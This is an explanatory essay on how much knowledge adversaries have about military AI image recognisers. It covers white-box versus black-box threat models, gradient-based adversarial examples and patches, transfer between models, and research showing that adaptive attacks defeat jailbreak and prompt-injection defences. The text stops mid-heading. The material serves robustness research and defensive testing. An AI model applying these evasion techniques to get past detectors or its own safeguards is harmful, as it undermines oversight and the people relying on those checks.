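# What Enemies Know About Military AI: White-Box Threat Models and Realistic Adversary Knowledge

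## Attacker knowledge, Kerckhoffs's principle and military secrecy

Armed forces use machine-learning models to pick out vehicles, aircraft and people in images from drones, missiles and satellites. An enemy can try to deceive such a model by altering what the camera records, and this gets easier the more the enemy knows about the model. In security research, a "threat model" is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Military cryptographers have long asked how much knowledge they should assume the enemy has, and engineers who build and test AI for weapons and surveillance now face the same question.

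In late May 2026, photographs from the war in Ukraine began to circulate on Telegram showing Russian army trucks with bold white markings. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones* shows two designs, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes, both in white over dark green and running across the wheels and tyres. A Russian military blogger called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, in a caption that appears in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, connected the paint with the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine flies with AI assistance.

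The Russians who painted the trucks may have known very little about the Hornet. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the images the model learned from. To try this, an enemy only has to guess that the developers collected pictures of plain green trucks. Russian engineers may know more than that. In October 2026 the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin asserted, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), that the Hornet has no "smart AI" and runs preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition. His description would fit either hand-written rules or a neural network that stays fixed after training, so it reveals little about how much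 anyone in Russia knows about the drone's inner workings.

Russia was making a similar guess when it laid tyres on the wings of its bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on top. An enemy who has the model can instead compute a pattern that will mislead it.

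### How an attacker computes a misleading image

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. The results become the input to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. The last layer produces one score for each class, such as truck, tank or tree, and the system reports the class with the highest score.

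Developers set the weights by training. They run many labelled images through the network, measure how wrong the scores are, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network comes to associate shapes, textures, markings and colours with each class. Russian vehicles often share a camouflage scheme, so the scheme becomes part of the pattern for "Russian truck", as Euromaidan Press notes. The architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and the weights together determine the output for every possible image.

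A training algorithm computes how the error changes as each weight changes. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and instead compute how a score changes as each pixel changes. These numbers, one per pixel, form the gradient of the score, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image moves the score fastest.

A toy example shows how much this helps. Suppose a recogniser has one layer and 10,000 pixels, its truck score is the sum of each pixel's brightness times a weight, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by one brightness step and lightens each of the others by one step. Every change lowers the score, which falls by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each pixel, the changes mostly cancel. The score typically shifts by √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, and half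 the time it rises. Both attacks alter the image by the same barely visible amount. Real networks have many layers, so the gradient changes as the image does, and the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, write the attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original image, k its true class and f_k the score for that class. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

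max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′) − f_k(x′)

subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to mislead a model. To make one, the attacker maximises the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the right class, and the classifier errs once this difference rises above zero. The distance limit d_max caps the total alteration. The bounds x_lb and x_ub limit each pixel separately, which lets the attacker keep some pixels fixed. For example, a soldier with a paintbrush can change the truck but not the field behind it. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that an attacker computes under limits of this kind.

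Such attacks are older than modern image recognition. By 2004 researchers had shown that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear text filter. For a time non-linear models looked safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the samples they tried. They suspected that the model's non-linear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio, Roli and colleagues then evaded non-linear models with a gradient-based attack, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable too. At about the same time Christian Szegedy and colleagues were trying to visualise what deep image networks had learned, and they looked for the smallest change that would flip a classification. They expected to see the object or its background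 change, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

### White-box, gray-box and black-box attacks

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge as four components, θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X is the set of input features (the pixels, for an image network), f is the learning algorithm (including the type of model), and w is the weights. A hat over a letter, as in ŵ, means that the attacker has only estimated that component.

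| Attack | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, θ = (D, X, f, w) | known | known | known | known |
| Gray-box with surrogate data, θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | estimated | known | known | estimated |
| Gray-box with surrogate learner, θ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | estimated | known | estimated | estimated |
| Black-box, θ = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | estimated | estimated | estimated | estimated |

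A gray-box attacker who lacks the weights collects similar data, trains a stand-in called a surrogate model, and computes adversarial examples against it. The attack succeeds if these examples also fool the real target, which is called transfer.

The bottom row contains estimates rather than blanks because, as Biggio and Roli point out, even a black-box attacker knows what task the model performs, and therefore roughly what data went into it. The Russian truck painters fit this row. They may not know which network the Hornet runs, but they know that the drone carries a camera, and they know well what Russian trucks look like from above.

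Definitions of "white-box" vary slightly. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including any protective measures around the model, and classes an attacker who has the model and its weights but not the training data as gray-box. However, an attacker can compute gradients from the architecture and weights alone. Researchers therefore commonly call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and any defence, whether or not the attacker also has the training images.

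### Design knowledge and feedback

The four components describe the design, but an attacker can also learn from what the system does. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, separates static information about a model (its weights, its exact architecture or a shortlist of possible architectures) from query-based information. A query is one input whose response the attacker can observe. The response may be a full set of scores or only the winning label. NIST similarly lists query access among an attacker's capabilities, separately from the attacker's knowledge.

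In the formal scheme of Fenaux and Kerschbaum, each source of query-based information has a count of the queries left, while static information has no such limit. They rank one source above another if an attacker who holds the first can compute whatever the second would provide. Scores therefore outrank labels, because the label is the class with the highest score, and weights outrank scores, because anyone who has the model can run it. An enemy who steals the weights gets unlimited feedback in private. An enemy who has only feedback must use it to estimate the model, and may run out of queries first.

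Classification rules, staff vetting and encrypted storage aboard a drone help to hide the design of its model, but they do not stop the crew of a truck from noticing whether the drone dived at them. Behaviour is easier to hide when a surveillance model marks vehicles on a screen in a distant headquarters. The people under observation may never see any of its outputs, and their best hope of learning how it behaves is to obtain a copy.

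Battlefield feedback is also hard to interpret. Remote pilots still fly the drones over Ukraine, according to *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab. A Russian observer who sees a drone pass over a striped truck cannot easily tell whether the paint confused the recogniser, the pilot preferred another target or the radio link failed. The observer gets less information than a label, in the survey's terms, and each query puts a truck at risk.

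### Kerckhoffs's requirements and Shannon's maxim

The best-known rule about what to assume an enemy knows comes from field telegraphy. In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. He examined the ciphers that armies then used and found most of them weak. Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, argues that the telegraph had changed the problem from protecting a message to protecting a whole communication system with many users. Kerckhoffs himself contrasted a few people who exchange letters for a while with army commanders, who must share one method indefinitely and cannot renegotiate it whenever they like. He had in mind France's recent defeat, in which, according to German newspapers, the lack of a secure cipher between besieged Paris and the generals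 in the provinces had greatly helped the besiegers in 1870.

He set six requirements for a military cipher:

1. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
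5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The requirement that a system remain secure after the enemy captures it is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system (the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices), not the key, which is the short secret that correspondents choose. He argued that if too many people hold this material, any engagement that one of them takes part in may compromise it.

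Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint, remark that readers often forget the clause about changing the key. The clause matters because an army can safely lose the machine only if it can replace what remains secret. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential but warned commanders not to count on it during the upheavals of a long campaign. A further difficulty with a target recogniser is that it has no obvious key. Its weights are secret, but every drone that runs the model carries them, much as officers carried the code dictionary, and replacing the weights requires new data, training and testing.

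Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) expressed the principle mathematically. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole family of transformations a cipher can perform and the probability of each key, and lacks only the key in use. He answered the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face by treating the choice of system as part of the key. This adds little uncertainty by his logarithmic measure, since three equally likely types of cipher add less than two bits. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect an enemy to discover their system eventually. Cryptographers shorten it to "the enemy knows the system", known as Shannon's maxim.

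Neither man's rule requires an army to publish anything. Petitcolas (2023), in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, writes that everything except the keys "should be considered public knowledge". Designers must therefore work as though the enemy had the method, but the army may still classify it. Kerckhoffs went further in one passage and wanted a cipher that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. Yet Guillot notes that Kerckhoffs ended the second half of his article by praising a new system then before the military telegraph commission and declining, for reasons of high propriety, to describe it. The principle allows an army to keep a design secret as an extra obstacle for the enemy, as long as security does not depend on that secrecy.

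### The disagreement over AI systems

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning mostly follow Kerckhoffs and Shannon, and want a defence to hold against an attacker who knows the whole design, because that tests the worst case. Many practitioners in the defence sector expect real enemies to know much less, since governments classify the designs and enemies get little feedback in war. Civilian computer security has the same dispute. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies models that detect network intrusions, holds that real attackers have no white-box access to a deployed model and get no answers to their queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may never compute a gradient, but assumes they would run much the same search using random changes instead.

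## The arguments for assuming full knowledge and for assuming less

The case for assuming a fully informed attacker rests on three premises:

1. Secrets leak, and their owner often does not know when.
2. An attacker who knows more can do everything a less informed attacker can, so a white-box test puts an upper limit on the damage.
3. A defence that stops only uninformed attackers gives its owner false confidence.

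If all three hold, developers should rely on a defence only after it has withstood a white-box test.

Shannon expected enemies to discover any system eventually, and AI developers have already had leaks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, describes a facial-recognition service whose misconfigured web server left its code and training data open to anyone. An outsider who found the server first could have prepared white-box attacks without the company noticing.

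### Defences that fell to informed attackers

The evidence on false confidence comes mostly from researchers who broke each other's defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year, all of which their developers claimed were robust against white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They deprived the attacker of a usable gradient, but the misleading images still existed, and an attacker could find them with another method.

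One common design puts a cleaning step g in front of the classifier f, so that the system computes f(g(x)). If g includes an operation such as rounding, it has no useful gradient and the standard attack stalls. However, a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, so g(x) ≈ x. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the image through both parts as usual, but pretended that g did nothing when they computed the gradient:

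gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the cleaned image g(x)

Each step was slightly off, but over many steps the attack still found misleading images. Against defences that alter each image at random, the attacks averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven defences classified none of the attacked images correctly.

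These defences were meant to withstand a fully informed attacker and did not rely on secrecy, but their developers tested them with attacks that did not suit the design. The defences failed once somebody used knowledge of the design to build an attack for it.

The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model reads for someone else. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and an adapted attack raised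 it to 96%. PIGuard, a more resistant filter, still let through 71% of adapted attacks.

Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs twice, once for the demand that a defence face an attacker who adapts to its design, and once for the convention that this attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. Kerckhoffs asked only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, and they likewise accept a defence that would take too much computing power to break, but not one that a cluster of processors could break in a day.

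Nasr and colleagues' results owe as much to persistence as to knowledge. They tested the effect of knowledge on MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same actions anyway, MELON flags an injected instruction. Attackers with no explicit knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and attackers who had its paper and code succeeded 95% of the time. Knowing the defence added 19 percentage points, but the attackers without that knowledge reached 76% by repeatedly trying and observing the results. An older automated attack that the study describes uses 256,000 queries, in 500 rounds of 512, to refine one short string of text. A truck crew under a drone would not get that many attempts. The study is strong evidence against testing with a fixed list of attacks, but weaker evidence about an enemy who gets little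 feedback.

### What a white-box test limits

One reason the upper limit is useful, even if every available defence fails a white-box test, is that the test still shows which defences are worse than others. Athalye and colleagues compared several defences on the same set of small photographs, allowing the attacker to change each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images, kept 47% accuracy. Four of the defences with obfuscated gradients kept between 0% and 9%.

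A total failure against informed attackers is also informative if the developer knows how the defence does against uninformed ones. If a defence stops nine in ten uninformed attackers and no informed ones, it works only while its details stay secret, and the developer knows how much protection a leak would remove. The white-box result does not help the developer choose between two defences that both score zero, so the developer has to compare how they do against less informed attackers.

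The upper limit is also harder to measure than the premise suggests. A tester who runs a weak attack will underestimate the damage. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 defences that later researchers found weaker than first reported. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the tester's white-box attack is not working properly, because an informed attacker can always ignore what they know.

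The limit also doesn't cover an attacker who alters more of the image than the test allowed. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, a model built to withstand small changes to every pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked. They also drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, which typically fooled the model within six queries and required no access to its weights, architecture or training data. A soldier with a tin of paint can likewise exceed a limit of 8 brightness levels. A recogniser could therefore pass a white-box test that allows only faint changes and still fail against somebody who knows nothing about it.

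### Contrived attackers and cheap tricks

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the attackers in research on defending machine learning models resemble any real ones. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found no real product or service where an attacker would have to follow that rule. A common example is a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car. They point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

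They also sketch a surveillance case in which a group of people are banned from an area where cameras match faces against a list and guards watch for suspicious behaviour. Small changes to a given photograph are a poor model of this problem, because any member of the group may try to get in, wearing any disguise that leaves the face mostly visible and looks natural to the guards.

Such examples mainly show that researchers have given the attacker too few options, though practitioners sometimes use them to argue for a less informed attacker. Many of the neglected options need no inside knowledge, so informed and uninformed attackers can both use them.

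Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first, which does bear on knowledge. If the attacker chooses a disguise without reference to the model, the disguise produces a fixed kind of image, and the defender can collect examples and retrain. The Hornet's developers could do this with photographs of striped trucks. If the attacker computes the disguise from the model's weights, there is no fixed kind of image to learn, because the attacker can compute a new pattern for the retrained model if they have its weights or a close enough surrogate. Inside knowledge therefore matters most over repeated rounds, and a single-round test may understate its value.

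*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence on what real attackers do. The researchers searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of them, until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The criminals had blurred or cropped logos and restyled or omitted company names, none of which requires computing a gradient.

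Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain, since a finished page rarely reveals how somebody made it. Their sample is also limited to pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. It therefore excludes any page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, which is the result a well-computed attack is designed to produce.

Even so, the few public cases from the war in Ukraine fit their account. Russia has a state's resources, yet it used tyres and white paint. This supports the practitioners' view that attackers try cheap methods first, and a defence that fails against cheap methods is not ready for anything else. These cases don't show what an enemy will do once the cheap methods stop working. Raff and colleagues, who mostly side with the practitioners, expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, attacks on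 the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

Commercial attackers also need volume. A spammer earns very little from each message and has to send many, which gives the defender plenty of examples to study. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, bet that his company would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, whose account of attacker knowledge has shaped the field, replied that the research was meant to expose weak methods, not to bypass a complete commercial product. An army, however, may need to hide one headquarters for one night. A method too laborious for a criminal business could be worth the effort to a state, and the defender might see it only once.

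### Access that companies grant and access that enemies take

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, which is the access a white-box evasion attack needs. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but not see inside the model, which is enough for some black-box attacks. A quarter gave outsiders no access to the training data, inputs, model or outputs.

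The survey also found a mismatch between the feedback attacks need and the feedback outsiders can get. Most of the black-box attacks with a stated budget that Grosse and colleagues compared need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. It was more common to allow none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but see no outputs, much like a vehicle crew under a surveillance drone. Grosse and colleagues want more research on transfer for this reason.

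These figures describe access that companies knowingly grant. No army grants the enemy access to its weights, so by this measure every classified system would count as closed, including any that a spy has already copied. Grosse and colleagues accept that respondents could report only the channels they knew of and that the real threat may be higher. Their survey also found that 48.1% of respondents start from somebody else's model and train it further. An outsider may be able to obtain that original model even if the company shares nothing.

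Another objection to white-box tests is that anyone with so much access would have easier ways to do harm. Raff and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model, when the same access would let them simply change the patient's record. Smith and Ingram, of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, make a similar argument in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). They hold that if an attacker can get into an AI system, ordinary cyber attacks are often more practical than mathematical ones.

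This is a good argument when an attacker gains knowledge and control together, as an intruder on a hospital network does. In war, an enemy can gain knowledge without control. An army that recovers a crashed drone may manage to extract its model and use it to design a pattern for its trucks, but it cannot use the wreck to change the software on the drones that are still flying. An intruder who gets into a developer's network can also copy the weights, so the cyber attacker whom Smith and Ingram consider more realistic may also become a white-box attacker.

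### The cost argument

Making a model robust costs money and usually some accuracy. Raff and colleagues work out how common attacks must be before the expense is worthwhile. In their model, A is the accuracy of an ordinary model, z is the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p is the share of inputs that come from an attacker. An ordinary error costs c_n, and an error that an attacker causes costs c_a. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. If training costs nothing extra, the two models do equally well when

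c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

The left side is the expected cost of errors with the ordinary model, and the right side is the expected cost with the robust one. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to z = Ap. For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Extra training costs raise the required accuracy further.

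Raff and colleagues put the probability of white-box evasion against an average company at about zero and class the threat as "Impractical". They therefore advise most companies against building robust models. They acknowledge that such values rest on their own judgement.

The result depends heavily on how harmful an error caused by an attacker is compared with an ordinary one. If it is ten times as harmful, the same equation gives 8.7 percentage points, instead of 0.95, as the accuracy the robust model can lose. A weapon's developers might set this ratio high, because an ordinary error loses one target, whereas a pattern that hides one truck may hide every truck that carries it.

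The model also treats p as fixed, but an enemy can choose when to attack. An army that has found a working pattern has good reason to save it for an important operation. The share of attacked inputs might then be close to zero for months and very high on the day of the operation. In a section of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow gives his own view that it is too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. He cites a robust model that is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. For a weapon, an average over all days would be the wrong figure to compare with that threshold.

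Raff and colleagues' cost argument is persuasive for an ordinary business, but they do not extend it to governments, because governments face other states that can pursue many kinds of attack at once. They recommend that governments and their suppliers assess each model and make the ones at highest risk more robust. In their case studies, robust methods helped most after data had been stolen, or when a company had to ship the model to users who could take it apart. A drone that comes down behind enemy lines is close to the second situation.

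### Designing, testing and publishing

A developer has to decide how much attacker knowledge to assume in design, how much to assume in testing, and what to publish. The answers can differ, but the two camps often argue as if there were a single choice.

**Designing.** Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about design. None of the defences that Athalye or Nasr and their colleagues broke meets it, and adversarial training meets it only partly. The principle can still apply to the whole system. Gilmer and colleagues note that a self-driving car must cope with a missing stop sign anyway, since signs blow over in the wind. Raff and colleagues suggest adding rules written by people, checking a random sample of the model's decisions, and retraining often enough that an attack soon goes out of date. A weapon's designers could similarly add a second type of sensor or have a person confirm the target.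 They can then assume that the enemy has the model without requiring the model to withstand attacks on its own.

Testers can assume an attacker who knows more than any the system must withstand, because nobody has to reject the system over a poor result. Apruzzese and colleagues consider perfect-knowledge attackers appropriate in research, but accept that companies will deal with more common threats first. They praise a group that tested a tool for identifying websites from network traffic, first against attackers unaware of the tool and then against attackers with progressively more knowledge and ability. Testing at several levels of attacker knowledge and ability shows how much of a system's protection depends on secrecy, which neither a white-box nor a black-box test can show alone.

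One of their reviewers thought it reasonable to claim that a defence resists attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to propose a defence that works only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues called the point legitimate, but did not want reviewers to reject papers merely because the attacker lacks perfect knowledge. For a military model, this suggests that evaluators may withhold the weights from testers if there is good evidence that the enemy lacks them, but should still reveal the method of defence. Nasr and colleagues similarly recommend that industry give human testers the details of every defence in the system.

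**Publishing.** An army can give the weights and design to testers with security clearance, run a full white-box test and keep the results classified. Nasr and colleagues want academics to release the code of their defences. They published their own attacks because they feared that developers would otherwise deploy weak defences, believing them to be strong. Apruzzese and colleagues also favour releasing code, but accept that an employer may forbid it to avoid giving attackers a complete view of the system. They suggest that companies release high-level diagrams instead, so that outside researchers can at least study realistic designs. For an army, the case for publication depends on whether outsiders would find flaws that cleared testers miss.

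## How much knowledge adds to an attack

The more an attack improves when the attacker has a model's weights, the more an army gains by keeping them secret and the more it loses if an enemy steals them. Researchers can measure this improvement by comparing how well the attack works with and without the weights. If the difference is small, secrecy adds little protection and a theft does little damage.

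### RAND's five levels of knowledge

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advises the Pentagon, published a test of this kind in December 2022, titled *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour photographs. Each is 32 pixels square and shows one of ten kinds of object, such as a truck, ship or dog. The network classified 73% of ordinary test images correctly. The researchers then attacked it with five different levels of knowledge about it.

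Every attack used the fast gradient sign method, which alters an image in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the network's error on the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels. The attack shifts each pixel up or down by a fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. An attacker who lacks the weights computes the gradient on a surrogate model instead.

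| Level | Training data | Architecture | Weights | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | not needed | known | known | 65 points | 8% |
| Data and architecture | known | known | unknown | 63 points | 10% |
| Data only | known | unknown | unknown | 57 points | 16% |
| Architecture only | unknown | known | unknown | 58 points | 15% |
| Black-box | unknown | unknown | unknown | 55 points | 18% |

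An attacker with the data and the architecture trained the same network again. The copy had different weights, because training starts from random numbers and attackers in the experiment did not know the defender's starting point. An attacker without the architecture always guessed wrong and built a network half the size of the defender's. (The report gives the sizes as 64 and 32 "hidden layers", but a note describes a three-layer network, so the figures probably refer to the width of the layers.) An attacker without the training data had to put together a separate set of images.

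Knowing only the training data added 2 points over the black-box attack, and knowing only the architecture added 3. Knowing both added 8, and knowing the weights as well added only 2 more. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for each level of knowledge, so the 1-point difference between the data and the architecture may be due to chance.

The researchers wondered whether the black-box attack did so well because CIFAR-10 images are very alike, which would make any surrogate trained on such images resemble the target. To check, they repeated the attack with a surrogate trained on heavily blurred images, to represent an enemy whose pictures come from a different sensor or have a different resolution. The target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

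The experiment was very different from an attack on a fielded weapon. The network was small, undefended and less accurate than publicly available ones, and the attacker could change every pixel in the image file. The single-step method also understates how much the weights help an attacker. An attacker who has them can repeat the step many times and might reduce accuracy to zero, which would widen the gap between white-box and black-box attacks from 10 points to 18. A black-box attacker often gains less from repetition, because the extra steps fit the image to peculiarities of the surrogate.

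Zhang and colleagues defended a model by scrambling the pixels of every input in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much weaker, however much the attacker knew about the model, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by about 20%.

The main result supports neither camp. Secrecy did little to protect this network, and an enemy who stole the weights would have gained little, because a recogniser that is right 18% of the time is of no more use to a commander than one that is right 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its weights and training data, because an enemy must spend more on the attack for each item it lacks. They concede in a note that disclosure gave their attacker only minor advantages, and that the Pentagon should weigh this against the cost of protection. They also recommend repeating the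 study on models the armed forces use.

### Why attacks transfer

Two networks that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar cues, so their gradients partly agree. In the toy recogniser described earlier, an attacker who knew all 10,000 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, could lower the truck score by 100, while random changes typically shifted it by 1. Suppose an attacker has a surrogate whose weights have the correct sign for a fraction q of the pixels. The changes to those pixels lower the score and the rest raise it, so the score falls by

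10,000 × 0.01 × (2q − 1) = 100(2q − 1)

If q is 0.6, the fall is 20. The surrogate is wrong on 40% of the pixels, which leaves the attack with a fifth of its full strength. That is still twenty times as strong as random changes. If the truck's score is 15 above that of the next class, the surrogate is good enough and having the weights would add nothing. If the lead is 50, only an attacker with the weights succeeds.

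Knowing the target model therefore adds little when the surrogate resembles it or when the attacker can alter the input more than the attack requires. RAND's attacker had plenty of spare capacity because it could alter the whole image. An attacker who can paint only one panel of a truck, and who loses detail to the printer and the camera, has much less.

### Measurements on detectors

To measure how much knowledge helps an attacker, researchers have to keep the target the same and vary what the attacker knows. In many studies, they instead design an attack on one model and try it on another. A drop in success may mean that the attacker lacked knowledge or that the second model is harder to fool.

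*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) allows the proper comparison because it uses each of three detectors in turn as the surrogate for the other two. The detectors combine colour and infrared pictures of vehicles taken from drones. The choice of surrogate made little difference, but the choice of target mattered more. Attacks hid vehicles from the detector COMO 59% to 64% of the time and from C2Former 87% to 91% of the time. The paper's explanation is that such detectors expect an object to appear in the same place in both pictures, and the attack moves it slightly in the infrared one. The researchers made this shift by editing the images, and a vehicle crew could not reproduce it with paint. All three detectors also learned from the same data, so the attackers were gray-box, lacking only the target's weights and architecture.

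Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found a larger relative gap. They simulated aerial views of vehicles with printed decals on their roofs, and subtracted the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size. Two of the models they attacked label each pixel as vehicle or background and differ only in the network that extracts features, which is ConvNeXt in one and Swin in the other. Having the weights more than doubled the attack's success against the ConvNeXt model, though they ran each attack only once.

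| Target | Attack designed on the target | Attack designed on another model |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's classifier (fall in accuracy) | 65 points | 55 to 63 points |
| YOLOv8, colour and infrared (vehicles hidden) | 89% | 78% to 83% |
| C2Former, colour and infrared (vehicles hidden) | 91% | 87% to 91% |
| COMO, colour and infrared (vehicles hidden) | 64% | 59% to 64% |
| ConvNeXt model, roof decal (gain over ordinary decal) | 15.2 points | 6.0 points |
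| Swin model, roof decal (gain over ordinary decal) | 5.6 points | 3.2 points |

Knowing a model's weights helps an attacker little if the model resists the attack anyway. Shrestha and colleagues designed their main decal with full access to the detector RetinaNet and the pixel-labelling model SegFormer-B0. In one run, it beat the ordinary decal by 1.7 points on RetinaNet, 12.7 points on SegFormer-B0 and 59.6 points on DeepLabv3, which they had not used in the design.

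Transfer is usually weakest between models of different families. In *SwitchPatch* (2025), a trigger designed to make the detector YOLOv3 miss objects worked 50% of the time against the related YOLOv5 and 26% of the time against EfficientDet, which has a different architecture. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports good transfer between models with similar architectures, but attacks did not transfer in either direction between Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and the newer Mask2Former.

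*AdvSerial* (2026), a study of clothing that hides people from surveillance cameras, compares seven earlier patterns designed on YOLOv2. They hid people from YOLOv2 40% to 69% of the time and from Faster R-CNN 20% to 30% of the time. Faster R-CNN also missed fewer people in plain white clothing (6%, compared with 17% for YOLOv2), so the attacker's ignorance of the detector explains only part of the drop. But the study's own pattern, also designed on YOLOv2, hid people from Faster R-CNN 79% of the time.

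There are other exceptions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches designed to transfer. Those made for YOLO models also worked against Faster R-CNN, and vice versa. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches made for older convolutional detectors also fooled classifiers based on transformers, a newer architecture. An army should not count on an unusual architecture to stop transfer, but an enemy who does not know the architecture has to guess it or design a pattern that works on several likely ones.

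### Knowing where the sensor will be

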